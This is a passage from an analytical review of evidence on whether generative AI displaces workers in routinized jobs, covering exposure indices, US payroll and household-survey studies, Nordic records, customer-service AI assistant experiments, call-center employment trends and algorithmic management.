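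Ratings of clerical work depend on the method. Mouchel and colleagues had seven models re-rate O*NET tasks using recent news, research and information about working conditions, then adjusted the scores toward actual use of Claude. Office and administrative support was among the groups that fell furthest below their 2023 scores. Paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86, while court reporters dropped from 0.96 to 0.21. The adjustment is skewed toward the kinds of people who use Claude, so the new scores aren't necessarily better. But anyone relying on clerical jobs ranking highest should check whether they still do under another method.

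### Which routine work?

These ratings give little support to the older idea that machines take over routine work in general. Henseke and colleagues found a correlation of −0.58 between their index and Frey and Osborne's probabilities, so the jobs that looked most automatable in 2013 now tend to look less exposed. Separating routine mental work from routine manual work helps explain why. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, had three language models rate O*NET tasks on features such as tacit knowledge and how much training data is available. Holding other exposure measures fixed, occupations with more routine mental work scored higher, and those with more routine manual work scored lower.

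However, the difference is small. An increase of one standard deviation in routine mental work adds about 0.05 points on a scale from 0 to 2. Management and scientific occupations have some of the highest scores on the same index. Among people who work at screens, routine seems to increase exposure somewhat, but less than working at a screen does.

A working paper from the International Labour Organization has evidence that applies more closely to the form-filling clerk. In *Disruption without Dividend?*, Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026) compared exposure ratings with workers' own reports of their tasks in seven countries. Workers in more exposed occupations use computers more and do less routine manual work. Nonroutine analysis and nonroutine dealings with people are most common in occupations with middling exposure and less common in the most exposed ones. The most exposed occupations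 are mostly clerical or specialized digital jobs, such as insurance agent, where people often follow manuals and even conversations tend to follow set steps. Gmyrek and colleagues put an occupation in the top category only if nearly all its tasks are exposed, so its workers have few unexposed tasks to turn to when AI takes one over.

This is the best support for the displacement claim from ratings, but it covers only rule-bound clerical work on computers. Warehouse work can be timed to the second, yet elementary storage occupations rank 76th of 78 in the British index. Programmers have far more say over how they work, and they rank near the top of several lists.

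Even for clerical work, the ratings can't distinguish a routinized job from a job made up of routine tasks. Bick and colleagues already ask people in the same occupation about the same tasks and get different answers about AI. If they also asked about scripts, quotas and permission to make exceptions, they could find out whether routinization explains some of the difference. They would still need to ask employers which tasks AI now does without a worker.

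## Employment and hiring data since 2022

Payroll records and official labor statistics come closer to testing the displacement claim than surveys of how workers use AI, because they count jobs. Those surveys can't reach the people an employer decided not to hire. The two main American studies, both with data through June 2026, broadly agree that total employment has held up but the number of young workers has fallen in the occupations where AI can do the most. Neither study measured whether employers had routinized those occupations beforehand.

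### Payroll records

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records from ADP, whose client firms employ more than 26 million American workers. They followed a fixed set of these firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by Eloundou's exposure scores.

Employment in these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the most exposed group it grew by about 4%, so there is no sign of job losses across the economy. Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young people who held exposed jobs in 2022, there would now be 110 if those jobs had kept pace with the rest, but there are only 89:

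1 − 89/110 = 0.19

The study's headline figure of 19% is a shortfall compared with other young workers, and almost half of it comes from growth in less exposed jobs. The same calculation gave 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

The gap opened through hiring. Hiring rates for young workers in the most and least exposed jobs diverged after 2022. The rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell in the most exposed jobs, at least as much as in the least exposed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use "displacement" only for people who lose a job they already have. The displacement claim also covers people whom employers would otherwise have hired, so the gap could still reflect displacement, though nobody can identify the individuals affected. Base pay followed similar trends in more and less exposed jobs.

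#### Automation and augmentation

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records of Claude conversations to test whether employment varies with how people use AI. The records distinguish automation, where people hand over a task, from augmentation, where they get help with it. The regression included three measures together for each occupation: how much people use Claude for its tasks, how much of that use is automation, and how much is augmentation. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in automation (a coefficient of −0.098). The coefficient was −0.036 for workers aged 26 to 30 and close to zero for those over 40. Augmentation had no clear relationship with young people's employment and a small positive one with employment among workers aged 41 to 49. More recent Claude records gave a similar coefficient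 for automation, −0.084.

Young people's jobs are therefore shrinking most where people delegate work to AI, and delegation matters more for displacement than exposure to AI does. The automation result links delegation to lower employment but doesn't show why people delegated the work. They may hand over a task because it follows a set procedure, because they can easily check the result, or because Claude is good at it. Programmers delegate a great deal, for example, but few of them follow a set procedure.

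### The household survey

*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2026) tests whether employment changed more between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026 in occupations whose exposure to AI had risen more. It uses the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey of about 60,000 households that produces the official US unemployment rate. To measure exposure, the researchers had language models from three companies rate how much of each occupation's work AI could do at four stages: before generative AI, with chatbots, with reasoning models, and with agents.

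The comparison adjusts for the age, sex, race, education and region of each occupation's workforce. One standard deviation is about 12 points on a 100-point scale, roughly the gap between the average office job and the average computer job. The results are in log points, which are close to percentages when small (a fall of 8.20 log points is a fall of 7.9%).

| Group | Change in number of workers for each standard deviation of added exposure, in log points | Standard error |
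|---|---|---|
| All workers | −1.89 | 1.45 |
| Under 30 | −8.20 | 1.92 |
| 30 to 49 | +0.66 | 1.60 |
| 50 to 64 | −0.83 | 1.88 |
| Under 30, no bachelor's degree | −9.80 | 2.58 |
| Under 30, with a degree | −2.87 | 3.46 |
| 30 to 49, with a degree | +4.49 | 2.13 |

The only clear declines are among workers under 30 and, within that group, those without a degree. The other estimates are less than about twice their standard errors, so they could easily be due to chance. Workers under 30 are about a quarter of the workforce, and a quarter of 8.20 is about 2, so their decline could account for the whole estimate for all workers.

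In this survey, young people without degrees appear to have lost more than young graduates, though the estimate for graduates is too imprecise to be sure the two groups differ. Much of the public worry has been about recent graduates.

Unemployment among young workers did not rise in the more exposed occupations. But the survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so someone a call center never hired doesn't count as an unemployed call-center worker. Dominski and colleagues also linked interviews with the same people in consecutive months and found that fewer young people were entering exposed occupations from unemployment or from outside the labor force, while those already there were no more likely to leave. The linked data are noisy, but like the payroll records, they indicate that the change is in hiring.

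The size of the effect depends heavily on the period measured. The estimate for workers under 30 is −3.18 for the three years ending in the last quarter of 2025, and −8.16 for the three years ending one quarter later. Each has a standard error of about 2.7, so some of the difference is probably noise. A second method, which uses every quarter since 2023, gives −5.05. A decline of between 3% and 8% seems a fairer summary than 8% alone.

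#### Which occupations account for the decline

Dominski and colleagues also calculated how much each occupation contributes to the estimate for workers under 30. For each occupation, let e be the increase in its exposure, minus the increase that the makeup of its workforce would predict. Let y be the change in its number of young workers, minus the predicted change, and let w be the number of young workers it started with. The estimate is:

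β = Σ(w × e × y) / Σ(w × e²)

An occupation's contribution is its w × e × y divided by the full denominator. The next table shows this for four made-up occupations of equal size (w = 1), so the denominator is 4.

| Occupation | e | y | e × y | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | +1 | −12 | −12 | −3.00 |
| Programming | +1 | +1 | +1 | +0.25 |
| Nursing | −1 | +8 | −8 | −2.00 |
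| Cooking | −1 | +3 | −3 | −0.75 |
| Total | | | −22 | −5.50 |

Nursing and cooking account for half of the negative estimate, even though both did better than predicted. The formula measures how much exposed and unexposed occupations diverge, which can happen because one group grows. Programming contributes almost nothing to the estimate, even though its exposure rose a lot, because its young workforce changed about as much as predicted.

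In the real data, office and administrative jobs account for 42% of the estimate but employ 13% of young workers. Customer service representatives alone account for about a quarter of the estimate. Computer and mathematical jobs, whose exposure rose the most, account for 2%. Occupations whose exposure rose less than average account for about two-fifths of the estimate. Among young workers without a degree, registered nurses contribute as much to the estimate as customer service representatives, even though the number of these nurses rose.

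The 42% therefore doesn't mean that 42% of the lost jobs were in offices. Dominski and colleagues also counted actual losses in the most exposed quarter of occupations, where customer service representatives made up 35% of the fall in the number of young workers. Secretaries, human resources workers, management analysts and bookkeeping clerks each made up 5% to 8%.

Employment in the comparison group can change for reasons unrelated to AI. If hospitals hired more young nurses to care for an aging population, the estimate would become more negative even if AI had no effect. To guard against this, Dominski and colleagues compared occupations only with others in the same broad group, such as one kind of office job with another. The estimate became slightly more negative, −9.72, so a boom in nursing can't be the main explanation. They also left out each broad group in turn. Without office and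 administrative jobs, the estimate shrank to −6.23, which suggests that clerical work accounts for the largest part of the decline but far from all of it.

This list of occupations supports the displacement claim more than any other employment evidence does. Customer service and clerical work are among the jobs that employers had routinized most thoroughly, while programmers, who have much more discretion, barely affect the result despite their high exposure. But the list also includes human resources workers and management analysts, who rarely follow scripts. The survey also lacks questions about scripts or quotas that could help separate routinization from the rival explanations for the losses in customer service.

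The 2% for computer jobs is also unreliable because, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out, the household survey includes only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25 in any month. In their far larger payroll sample, employment of young software developers fell substantially. But their overall estimate for young workers barely changes when computer occupations are excluded, so in both studies the result does not come mainly from programmers.

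### Other reasons why young people might be losing ground

Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways besides their exposure to AI. They employ more graduates, more of their work can be done from home, and they boomed during the pandemic. The next table shows how the payroll estimate changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for some of these differences. The estimate compares employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations.

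| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Whether people can do the job from home | −17.3 |
| Share of job ads offering remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 |
| Interest rates, remote job ads and college share together | −8.0 (not statistically significant) |

#### Interest rates

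The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. If higher rates were the main cause of the fall in young workers' employment, rate-sensitive occupations should have lost the most young workers. But the most rate-sensitive jobs tend to be in fields like construction, where AI exposure is low, so adjusting for rate sensitivity barely changes the result. The sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects how rates affect industries that produce goods, so it may miss how higher borrowing costs affected software companies. However, the result also holds when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms.

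#### Education

Adjusting for college share is the only adjustment that cuts the payroll estimate in half, and the result is hard to interpret. The pandemic may have left recent graduates less prepared, which would hurt occupations that hire graduates even without AI. Alternatively, AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge colleges teach, in which case adjusting for college share removes part of AI's own effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as the ends of a range.

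Education is unlikely to explain everything, because Dominski and colleagues adjust for it and still find a clear decline. In the payroll records, exposed occupations also lost young workers even where fewer than 30% of people have degrees.

#### Remote work

Employers may hire fewer beginners because it is hard to train them remotely. Dominski and colleagues cite an estimate by Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais that remote work explains about two-thirds of the rise in unemployment among young graduates. They also cite Lambert and Schindler, who used online professional profiles and job ads and found that the link with AI fell to about zero once they accounted for remote work.

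Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as they could on the payroll data and got the opposite result. With AI exposure and remote work in the same regression, only AI exposure predicted a falling share of young people among new hires. The two teams used different data, and Lambert and Schindler defined juniors by a seniority label rather than by age.

In the household survey, adjusting for the growth of remote work since 2023 leaves the decline almost unchanged, at −7.60. Adjusting for how common remote work is in an occupation, with or without also adjusting for its growth, shrinks the decline to between −4.42 and −5.67. Remote work may therefore explain up to half of the decline, but probably not the rest.

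#### Trends before ChatGPT

Frank and colleagues, whom both American studies cite, found that the job market for exposed occupations was already getting worse before ChatGPT. In the payroll records, the size of the decline depends on the starting date. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, because the pandemic hit restaurants and shops harder than offices. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic rise and returned exposed jobs to roughly their earlier relative position by November 2022. The other 17 came later, and a return to normal can't explain them. The same comparison in the household survey for the years just before ChatGPT shows almost no effect (−0.70).

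#### An unusual set of employers

ADP's customers are larger than the average American firm and employ more people in exposed jobs. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 percentage points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a much larger government survey. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 23.1 and 21.3 points. They differ in education, health and public administration, where the government survey shows exposed jobs growing faster. The 19% should therefore not be applied to the whole country, but the similar results in professional services and finance make it hard to dismiss.

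The estimates within firms are less reliable. They compare exposed and unexposed jobs at the same employer, so a decline can't be explained by young people in exposed jobs working for struggling companies. In 2025, this method showed a decline of 11.7 log points for the most exposed group. After Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved their data processing, the decline shrank to 5.3 log points, which is not statistically significant.

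### The Nordic evidence

The most serious contrary evidence comes from the Nordic countries, whose governments keep employment records on nearly everyone. Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in eleven exposed occupations to official records. In the first version of their study, from 2025, they found that chatbots had no significant effect on pay or hours, and they ruled out average effects larger than 1%.

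The survey covered people already in these occupations, so its results on pay and hours can't show whether employers had stopped hiring beginners. But Dominski and colleagues cite three later studies that look at young workers and also find little effect, one from Finland (Kauhanen and Rouvinen) and two from Norway (Facius and Iacono; Hernæs and Kostøl).

The lack of a similar decline in Nordic records is a serious problem for the view that AI caused the American decline, since Nordic companies can buy the same AI systems. Strict rules against firing don't explain the difference well, because the adjustment in America came through hiring, and Denmark makes firing fairly easy. Timing may explain part of the difference. The American estimates are much larger in 2026 than in 2025, so a study whose data end earlier should find a smaller effect. If Nordic records through 2026 still show no similar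 decline, the American decline probably has a large cause other than AI.

Fairlie and Wu found no rise in unemployment among recent American graduates through the summer of 2026. This fits the household survey, which shows the clearest decline among young people without degrees, in the form of fewer workers rather than higher unemployment.

### Routine work and AI exposure side by side

A direct test of the displacement claim would compare how well routinization and AI exposure each predict job losses. Jeong's *Cognitive-Level Heterogeneity in the Employment Effects of Routine Intensity and AI Exposure* comes closest, using the Current Population Survey from 2003 to April 2026. Two language models rated O*NET tasks from 0 to 1 on how routine they are and on how much they depend on mental rather than physical work. Jeong then split occupations into mainly mental and mainly physical groups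 and removed each occupation's pre-2023 trend to see whether routine occupations did better or worse than that trend would predict.

| | More routine occupations after 2023 | More AI-exposed occupations after 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly physical work | Did worse | No clear difference |
| Mainly mental work | Did better | Did worse |

Among physical jobs, routine ones fell behind but exposed ones did not, which looks like a continuation of older automation. The result for mental work, which is the relevant one here, contradicts the displacement claim. By 2025 and 2026, a fully routine desk occupation would have had about 100,000 to 150,000 more workers, relative to its trend, than a completely nonroutine one. Two occupations 0.3 apart on the routineness scale would differ by 30,000 to 45,000 workers.

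Jeong tested routine work and AI exposure in separate regressions and found coefficients with opposite signs. The signs would probably remain opposite if both measures were in the same regression, because their correlation among desk jobs is only 0.12, and combining nearly unrelated predictors usually changes the results little.

The comparison with past trends is a bigger concern. Many clerical occupations have been shrinking for decades. If one of them used to lose 3% of its workers a year and now loses 2%, it counts as doing better. Jeong is clear about this, but the result is therefore compatible with routine desk jobs continuing to disappear. The method also projects a curved trend from 2003–2022 several years forward, and a small error in the curve can grow into a large one. The analysis has only about 123 occupation groups, and because it counts workers instead of percentage changes,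 the largest occupations have the most influence.

The routine score also rates roughly how easy a task is to automate, rather than how routinized it is. A task gets a 1 only if current technology can do it without human oversight. The score agrees fairly well with several older measures of routine tasks, but the models gave "resolve customer complaints" only 0.3 and 0.4 because complaints vary and need empathy. The score would be the same even if a call center scripted every sentence of that conversation. Jeong's paper is therefore weak evidence against the economists' theory of routine tasks as applied to AI and desk work, and it provides very little evidence about jobs that employers have routinized.

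#### Exposure in one task or in all of them

Routinization might endanger workers by leaving them with only one kind of task, as discussed in an earlier section. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on this mechanism. It uses résumés to identify how companies used AI between 2010 and 2023, and matches those uses to the tasks of each occupation in the same company.

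In a job with ten equally long tasks, average exposure is 30% whether AI can do 30% of every task or all of three tasks and none of the rest. But in the second case, the worker can move to the seven tasks that AI can't do. Hampole and colleagues found that an occupation's share of a company's employment fell by about 14.5% over five years when its average exposure was one standard deviation higher, and rose by about 7.5% when its exposure was one standard deviation more concentrated in a few tasks.

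Companies that adopt AI may differ from others in ways that also affect employment. To separate AI's effect from these differences, Hampole and colleagues used the universities each company had traditionally hired from. If those universities produced more AI graduates, the company could adopt AI more cheaply, for reasons mostly unrelated to its need for clerks or analysts.

The result supports the idea that having other tasks protects workers. But Hampole and colleagues did not study how jobs became narrow, and highly skilled specialists can have narrow jobs too. Their data end in 2023, so the results mostly describe AI from before chatbots. Hampole and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which Gathmann, Grimm and Winkler found that AI lowered demand for abstract tasks and raised it for some routine ones, which is consistent with Jeong.

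### Are beginners' tasks more routinized, or only more codified?

The decline among young people might support the displacement claim if employers give beginners the most routinized work. Hosseini and Lichtinger make a similar assumption in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025). They used the résumés of 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms, and counted a firm as an AI adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. About 10,400 firms had done so by March 2025.

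Junior employment followed similar trends at adopters and other firms until the end of 2022. Over the next six quarters, it fell by about 9% at adopters relative to the others, while the trend in senior employment did not change. The junior decline again came mainly from slower hiring. Adopters also began dropping AI-exposed tasks from their ads for junior jobs, which is more direct evidence of AI's involvement than a fall in headcount alone.

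The decline began in early 2023, before most firms could have automated much with a chatbot, which raises some doubt that automation caused it. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon. If so, part of the decline reflects employers' forecasts and could reverse if those forecasts were wrong.

Hosseini and Lichtinger describe junior work as "simpler, more routinized tasks" and give debugging code and reviewing legal documents as examples. These tasks may be tedious, but employers don't give junior programmers a set procedure for finding a bug. The study compares jobs by seniority and AI exposure, and neither measures whether an employer has prescribed how to do the work.

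#### Codified knowledge

Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer a different explanation. Beginners mostly have codified knowledge, which AI can learn from documents, while experienced workers also have tacit knowledge, which it can't. To explore this, they scored occupations on how much they depend on each kind of knowledge. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that depend more on codified knowledge, and older workers' employment grew faster in occupations that depend more on tacit knowledge. When they adjusted for the share of workers with degrees, only the second result remained statistically significant.

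The scores are an awkward measure of routinization. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say in the main text that the scores are based on required education and experience, together with O*NET ratings, but in an appendix they describe having a language model rate 7,514 job titles from 1 to 10. The model's instructions list recording information and checking compliance with standards as codified, which comes close to rule-following. They also list physics, law and medicine as codified, and customer service and handling complaints as tacit. A doctor could therefore score higher on codified knowledge than a call-center agent who reads from a script.

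In the household survey, the estimate is −9.80 for young people without degrees and −2.87 for those with them. If AI mainly replaced what people learn in college, the graduates should have lost more. Customer service representatives also use codified knowledge, but it comes from their company's scripts and help pages instead of a textbook, and writing those scripts is part of routinizing the job. "Codified" therefore covers both knowledge taught in college and knowledge an employer has written down, and only the second kind supports the displacement claim.

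Younger workers are losing ground in these jobs, but older workers mostly aren't. If scripts were the whole explanation, both groups should be losing ground, because a script constrains a 50-year-old agent as much as a 23-year-old one. The difference favors an explanation based on what beginners know over one based on how employers organize the job.

A fall in the number of young workers isn't conclusive, because a company that shrinks by not replacing people who leave ends up with fewer young workers whatever its reason for shrinking. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that firms cut hiring of young people in exposed jobs below the level needed to keep their numbers steady, and did not do so for other workers. On this evidence, beginners' tasks are probably more codified than other people's. It is unknown whether they are also more routinized, though this seems quite plausible in customer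 service.

#### Measuring beginners' tasks before AI changed them

Employers are already changing the jobs that researchers would need to measure. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, rated the tasks in 9.4 million American job ads from January 2021 to June 2025. Average exposure to AI fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023 onward, about 52% of the decline came from employers advertising different jobs, and about 39% came from changes to the tasks within the same kinds of jobs. Both changes were important in junior ads, while the change in senior ads came mainly from the mix of jobs advertised.

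Wang and colleagues also found that ads for senior jobs had higher average exposure to AI than ads for junior jobs, so junior jobs can't be disappearing simply because AI can do more of the tasks in them.

Measuring beginners' tasks today would therefore partly measure the effects of AI. Job ads and job descriptions from before ChatGPT that mention scripts, quotas or approval rules would be a better source. Researchers would have to match them to later hiring by the same employers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't do this because ADP removes the firms' names.

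Researchers with matched records could compare hiring for the same job between employers that script the work and employers that don't. If routinization is the cause, employers that use scripts should have cut back on hiring both beginners and experienced applicants, because both would follow the same script. If the cause is that beginners rely on codified knowledge, employers should have cut back mainly on hiring beginners, whether or not they used scripts.

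## Workplace studies of jobs run by scripts and metrics

No published study seems to have compared employers who script a job with employers who leave the same job to the worker's judgment to see which replaced more people with AI. Existing research therefore doesn't isolate the effect of management style from that of the work itself. Workplace studies can still show how managing by metrics could make a job easier to automate, and some come close to separating the two effects.

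### How metrics prepare a job for AI

Suppose a customer calls an internet company because a router keeps failing. The company's software opens a ticket, labels it as a connection fault, records the call, and logs how long the agent took and whether the customer called again that week. A supervisor may mark the recording against a checklist, and the customer may get a text message asking for a rating. The company collects this information to manage the agent, but a developer can use nearly all of it to automate the job.

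The recording is an example of how to do the work. Developers can use the ratings and repeat calls to choose which examples to copy, and also as the score that reinforcement learning requires. The ticket gives each task a beginning, an end and a label, so an employer can give password resets to an AI system and leave billing disputes to people. This would be much harder in a job where tasks run into each other.

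The company's averages come in when a manager has to decide whether automation is worthwhile. Suppose a call costs $5 when a person handles it. An AI system costs $0.20 per call and settles 60% of calls, and people take the other 40%. The average cost is:

$0.20 + 0.4 × $5 = $2.20

A manager who has these figures can quickly make the case for automation. The partners of a small law firm probably don't know what it costs them to answer a client's question, so they have no figure to compare with the cost of automating it.

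A company that only counts how many calls end without a human agent can also underestimate its costs. If a quarter of the calls that the system "settled" come back because the router still fails, people have to handle another 15 calls in every 100, which raises the average cost by $0.75 to $2.95.

### An AI assistant in customer support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), the best-known study of AI in customer support, shows clearly how a company's records can become an AI system, though the model it tested is now several generations old. The study followed 5,172 agents who answered chats for a large American seller of business software. The company gave them an assistant that ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. It read each chat and suggested replies, which agents could edit or ignore. Agents got the assistant at different times, so the researchers could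 compare those who had it with those still waiting.

The AI assistant raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15% on average, and by about 30% among less skilled and less experienced agents. With the assistant, agents who had two months of experience in the job did as well as agents without it who had more than six. The most skilled agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their conversations fell a little.

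Beginners gained so much because the developers had trained the assistant to suggest the kind of reply that had worked in past chats. The training data included whether the agent solved the problem, how long it took and whether the agent was a top performer. After the assistant was introduced, less skilled agents began to write more like skilled ones. When software failures stopped the suggestions, agents were still more productive than before they first used the assistant, so they had apparently learned from it.

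In Braverman's account, too, companies collect what their best workers know, but this one did it without interviewing workers or timing them in person. Metrics were essential because the developers used them to choose whose chats to copy. Scripts seem to have mattered much less. The best agents were worth copying because they did things other agents didn't, and much of this presumably came from tacit knowledge that no manual contained. If every agent had read out the same sentences, the developers would have had little to learn from the best ones. A very strict script may therefore make a company's recordings less valuable, although the developers could then use the script itself.

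The assistant helped most with moderately rare problems, which agents seldom saw but which appeared often enough in the records for the system to learn from. It added little on common problems because agents already knew how to deal with them. Those common problems may still be the easiest to hand over completely, which is a reason to distinguish help from delegation.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond had no data on wages or on how many agents the company wanted to employ. If customers bring the same number of problems and each agent solves 15% more per hour, 87 agents can do the work of 100 (1 / 1.15 = 0.87). But beginners become useful sooner, which could make companies more willing to hire them. The researchers mention this possibility, but also that companies might build more powerful systems to replace the agents altogether.

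#### The Alibaba experiment

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. Its customer service agents handle refunds, returns and late deliveries in short chats, often several at once, and follow fairly standardized procedures. Randomly selected agents got an AI assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a proposed solution at the start of each chat.

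The assistant made agents faster and earned them better customer ratings, but customers came back with the same problem within three days about as often as before. An employer who tracked only speed and ratings would miss this. The weakest agents again gained the most, while the top fifth got lower ratings and more returning customers. Ni and colleagues think the tool interfered with how these top agents juggled several chats, because they spent longer away from each customer and replied more slowly. Blind trust in the AI probably doesn't explain the decline, since the top agents used its suggestions less than others did.

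The two studies' different results could reflect how standardized the work was, since the software company's agents had longer and more complicated conversations than Alibaba's. But the studies also differ in country, customers, year and AI model, and any of these could explain the results.

Alibaba's customers also talk first to a chatbot that chooses from a fixed set of actions, and they reach a person only if it fails. The company had therefore delegated many of its most standardized cases to the chatbot before the experiment began, so the agents' remaining work was probably less routine than the service as a whole. Measuring how routine such a job is today will miss the tasks that were already automated.

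### Employment in call centers

Customer service representatives accounted for about a third of the recent fall in the number of young workers in the most exposed American occupations. The decline now extends well beyond the United States. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published by the workforce data company Revelio Labs in October 2026, puts worldwide call center headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount was lower than a year earlier in only the last eight of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, and the latest fall was the steepest. The decline began in high-income countries.

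A fall of this size doesn't require many layoffs. About half of customer service agents leave within a year, according to a McKinsey figure in the news story *AI shakes up the call center industry*. At that rate, a center with 1,000 agents has to hire about 500 people a year to stay the same size. If it hires 480, it shrinks by 2%, roughly the annual rate of the global decline, without laying anyone off.

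Revelio Labs also compared call centers with other office work in middle-income countries. Both grew together until ChatGPT appeared, but since then call centers have stalled or shrunk while other office jobs have kept growing. This supports the displacement claim, because call centers are more routinized than most offices and a general slump would have hurt both. It does not rule out the rival explanations, because call centers also depend more on language and their results are easier to check. Only 10.8% of call center workers who change jobs move into technical support, customer success or software and data, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half go to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

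By contrast, *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), a Straits Times column by the economist JC Punongbayan, reports job growth in the Philippines, one of the world's main suppliers of call-center work. Contact centers and related business services there added about 60,000 workers in 2025, an increase of nearly 4%, bringing the total to 1.68 million. Punongbayan points out that such totals can't isolate the effect of AI, because companies may cut some jobs while adding others and might have hired even more without AI.

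The Philippine figures come from an industry association and include business services other than call centers, so they do not necessarily contradict Revelio Labs. But if employment really is growing there while it falls in richer countries, routinization can't be the reason for the difference, because Filipino agents often do the same scripted work for the same foreign clients. Wages are a more likely reason, since an AI system that saves money when it replaces an American agent may save very little when it replaces a Filipino one. AI may also help work move abroad. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labor more easily when language is less of a barrier, and the magazine cites earlier research in which automatic translation of eBay listings raised exports by 17.5%.

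Call center companies intend to use AI to cut costs. Revelio Labs notes that TP, one of the largest, wants to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and other cost reductions. The head of its competitor TaskUs has said that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25% to 50%. These figures are a target and an estimate, and both companies have an interest in sounding efficient to their clients.

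Some companies have cut staff too early. The LessWrong essay *Where will call center workers go* puts the cost of a call at $2 to $10 with a human agent and pennies with AI, but also mentions prominent companies that let their agents go and soon rehired them. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 agents. A year later its chief executive said that focusing too much on cost had lowered the quality of service, and the company began hiring people again. In 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia decided to cut 45 customer service jobs after it introduced a voice bot. The bank said the bot had reduced calls, but the union said calls were increasing. Within weeks the bank apologized and reversed the decision.

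Both mistakes came partly from metrics, which made the managers confident that the machine could do the job but did not cover everything the staff had been doing. AI may therefore arrive sooner in heavily measured workplaces and also fail more often at first. But the reversals are small compared with the worldwide decline, and cheaper or better systems could change the decision again.

### Algorithmic management

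Software now does much of the measuring without a human supervisor. In algorithmic management, software assigns work, evaluates it and helps decide rewards and punishments. *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work* (2025) names Uber as one of the first companies to control workers this way.

Hornung summarizes a model by Katherine Kellogg and colleagues in which algorithms direct workers by recommending and restricting, evaluate them by recording and rating, and discipline them by rewarding and replacing. In a call center, software might recommend the next sentence and block refunds above $20. It might also record every call, rank the agents, give the best ones first choice of shifts and drop those at the bottom. "Replacing" here means exchanging one worker for another, so algorithmic management can be harsh without eliminating the jobs it controls. Supervisors are at more immediate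 risk of losing their jobs to the software because it does part of their work.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite research by Milanez and colleagues, which found that 90% of employers in the United States and 79% across European countries use some form of algorithmic management. They also report that 23% of workers said it had harmed their job satisfaction and 29% said monitoring made them uncomfortable. Because adoption is so widespread, knowing that an employer uses algorithmic management does little to help predict whether it will replace its staff. A useful study would have to record how tightly the software controls the work.

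AI is also extending this kind of control to jobs that were hard to measure before. Tech Times UK's *'You Are Being Watched'* (2026) reports that Co-op Legal Services, a British company, uses AI to grade its staff's phone calls against more than 50 criteria. A supervisor would have time to grade only a few calls this way, but software can grade them all. Bussewitz (2026), in *As workplace surveillance grows*, describes a pharmacist who reviewed blood tests and adjusted medication for people with chronic diseases. That work is hard to script, but her managers still tracked the number and length of her appointments and told her to spend less time with patients.

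In cases like Co-op's, AI comes first and produces the graded records that might later help automate the job. A few years from now, a researcher who finds detailed metrics alongside AI could easily conclude that the metrics came first.

### Do people with more freedom use AI more?

The European Working Conditions Survey collects data from individual workers on both their tasks and how they are managed, so it allows a better comparison of the two than most sources do. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) uses the 2024 round, which covered about 36,600 workers in 35 countries. Of these workers, 12% said they used generative AI or similar tools at work. The share was nearly a quarter in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and 1.5% in the least exposed fifth.

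Henseke then compared employees within the same broad occupation to test what makes people in exposed occupations more likely to use AI. Two of the measures describe the work itself. The abstract measure covers tasks such as solving problems and making difficult decisions, and the routine measure covers monotonous and repetitive tasks. Two others are closer to management. One is employees' control over the order, method and speed of their own work, which is part of what discretion means here. The other is their say in wider decisions, such as objectives and how to improve the way people work.

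The table shows how much each characteristic strengthens the link between exposure and use. For example, suppose that among employees with average control over their work, the share who use AI is 5 percentage points higher in an occupation one standard deviation more exposed. Among employees whose control is one standard deviation above average, the difference would be 5 + 1.7 = 6.7 points.

| Characteristic of the job | Tested by itself, in percentage points | Tested together with the others |
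|---|---|---|
| Abstract tasks | +3.1 | +1.9 |
| A say in workplace decisions | +2.5 | +1.6 |
| Control over one's own work | +1.7 | +0.4 (not significant) |
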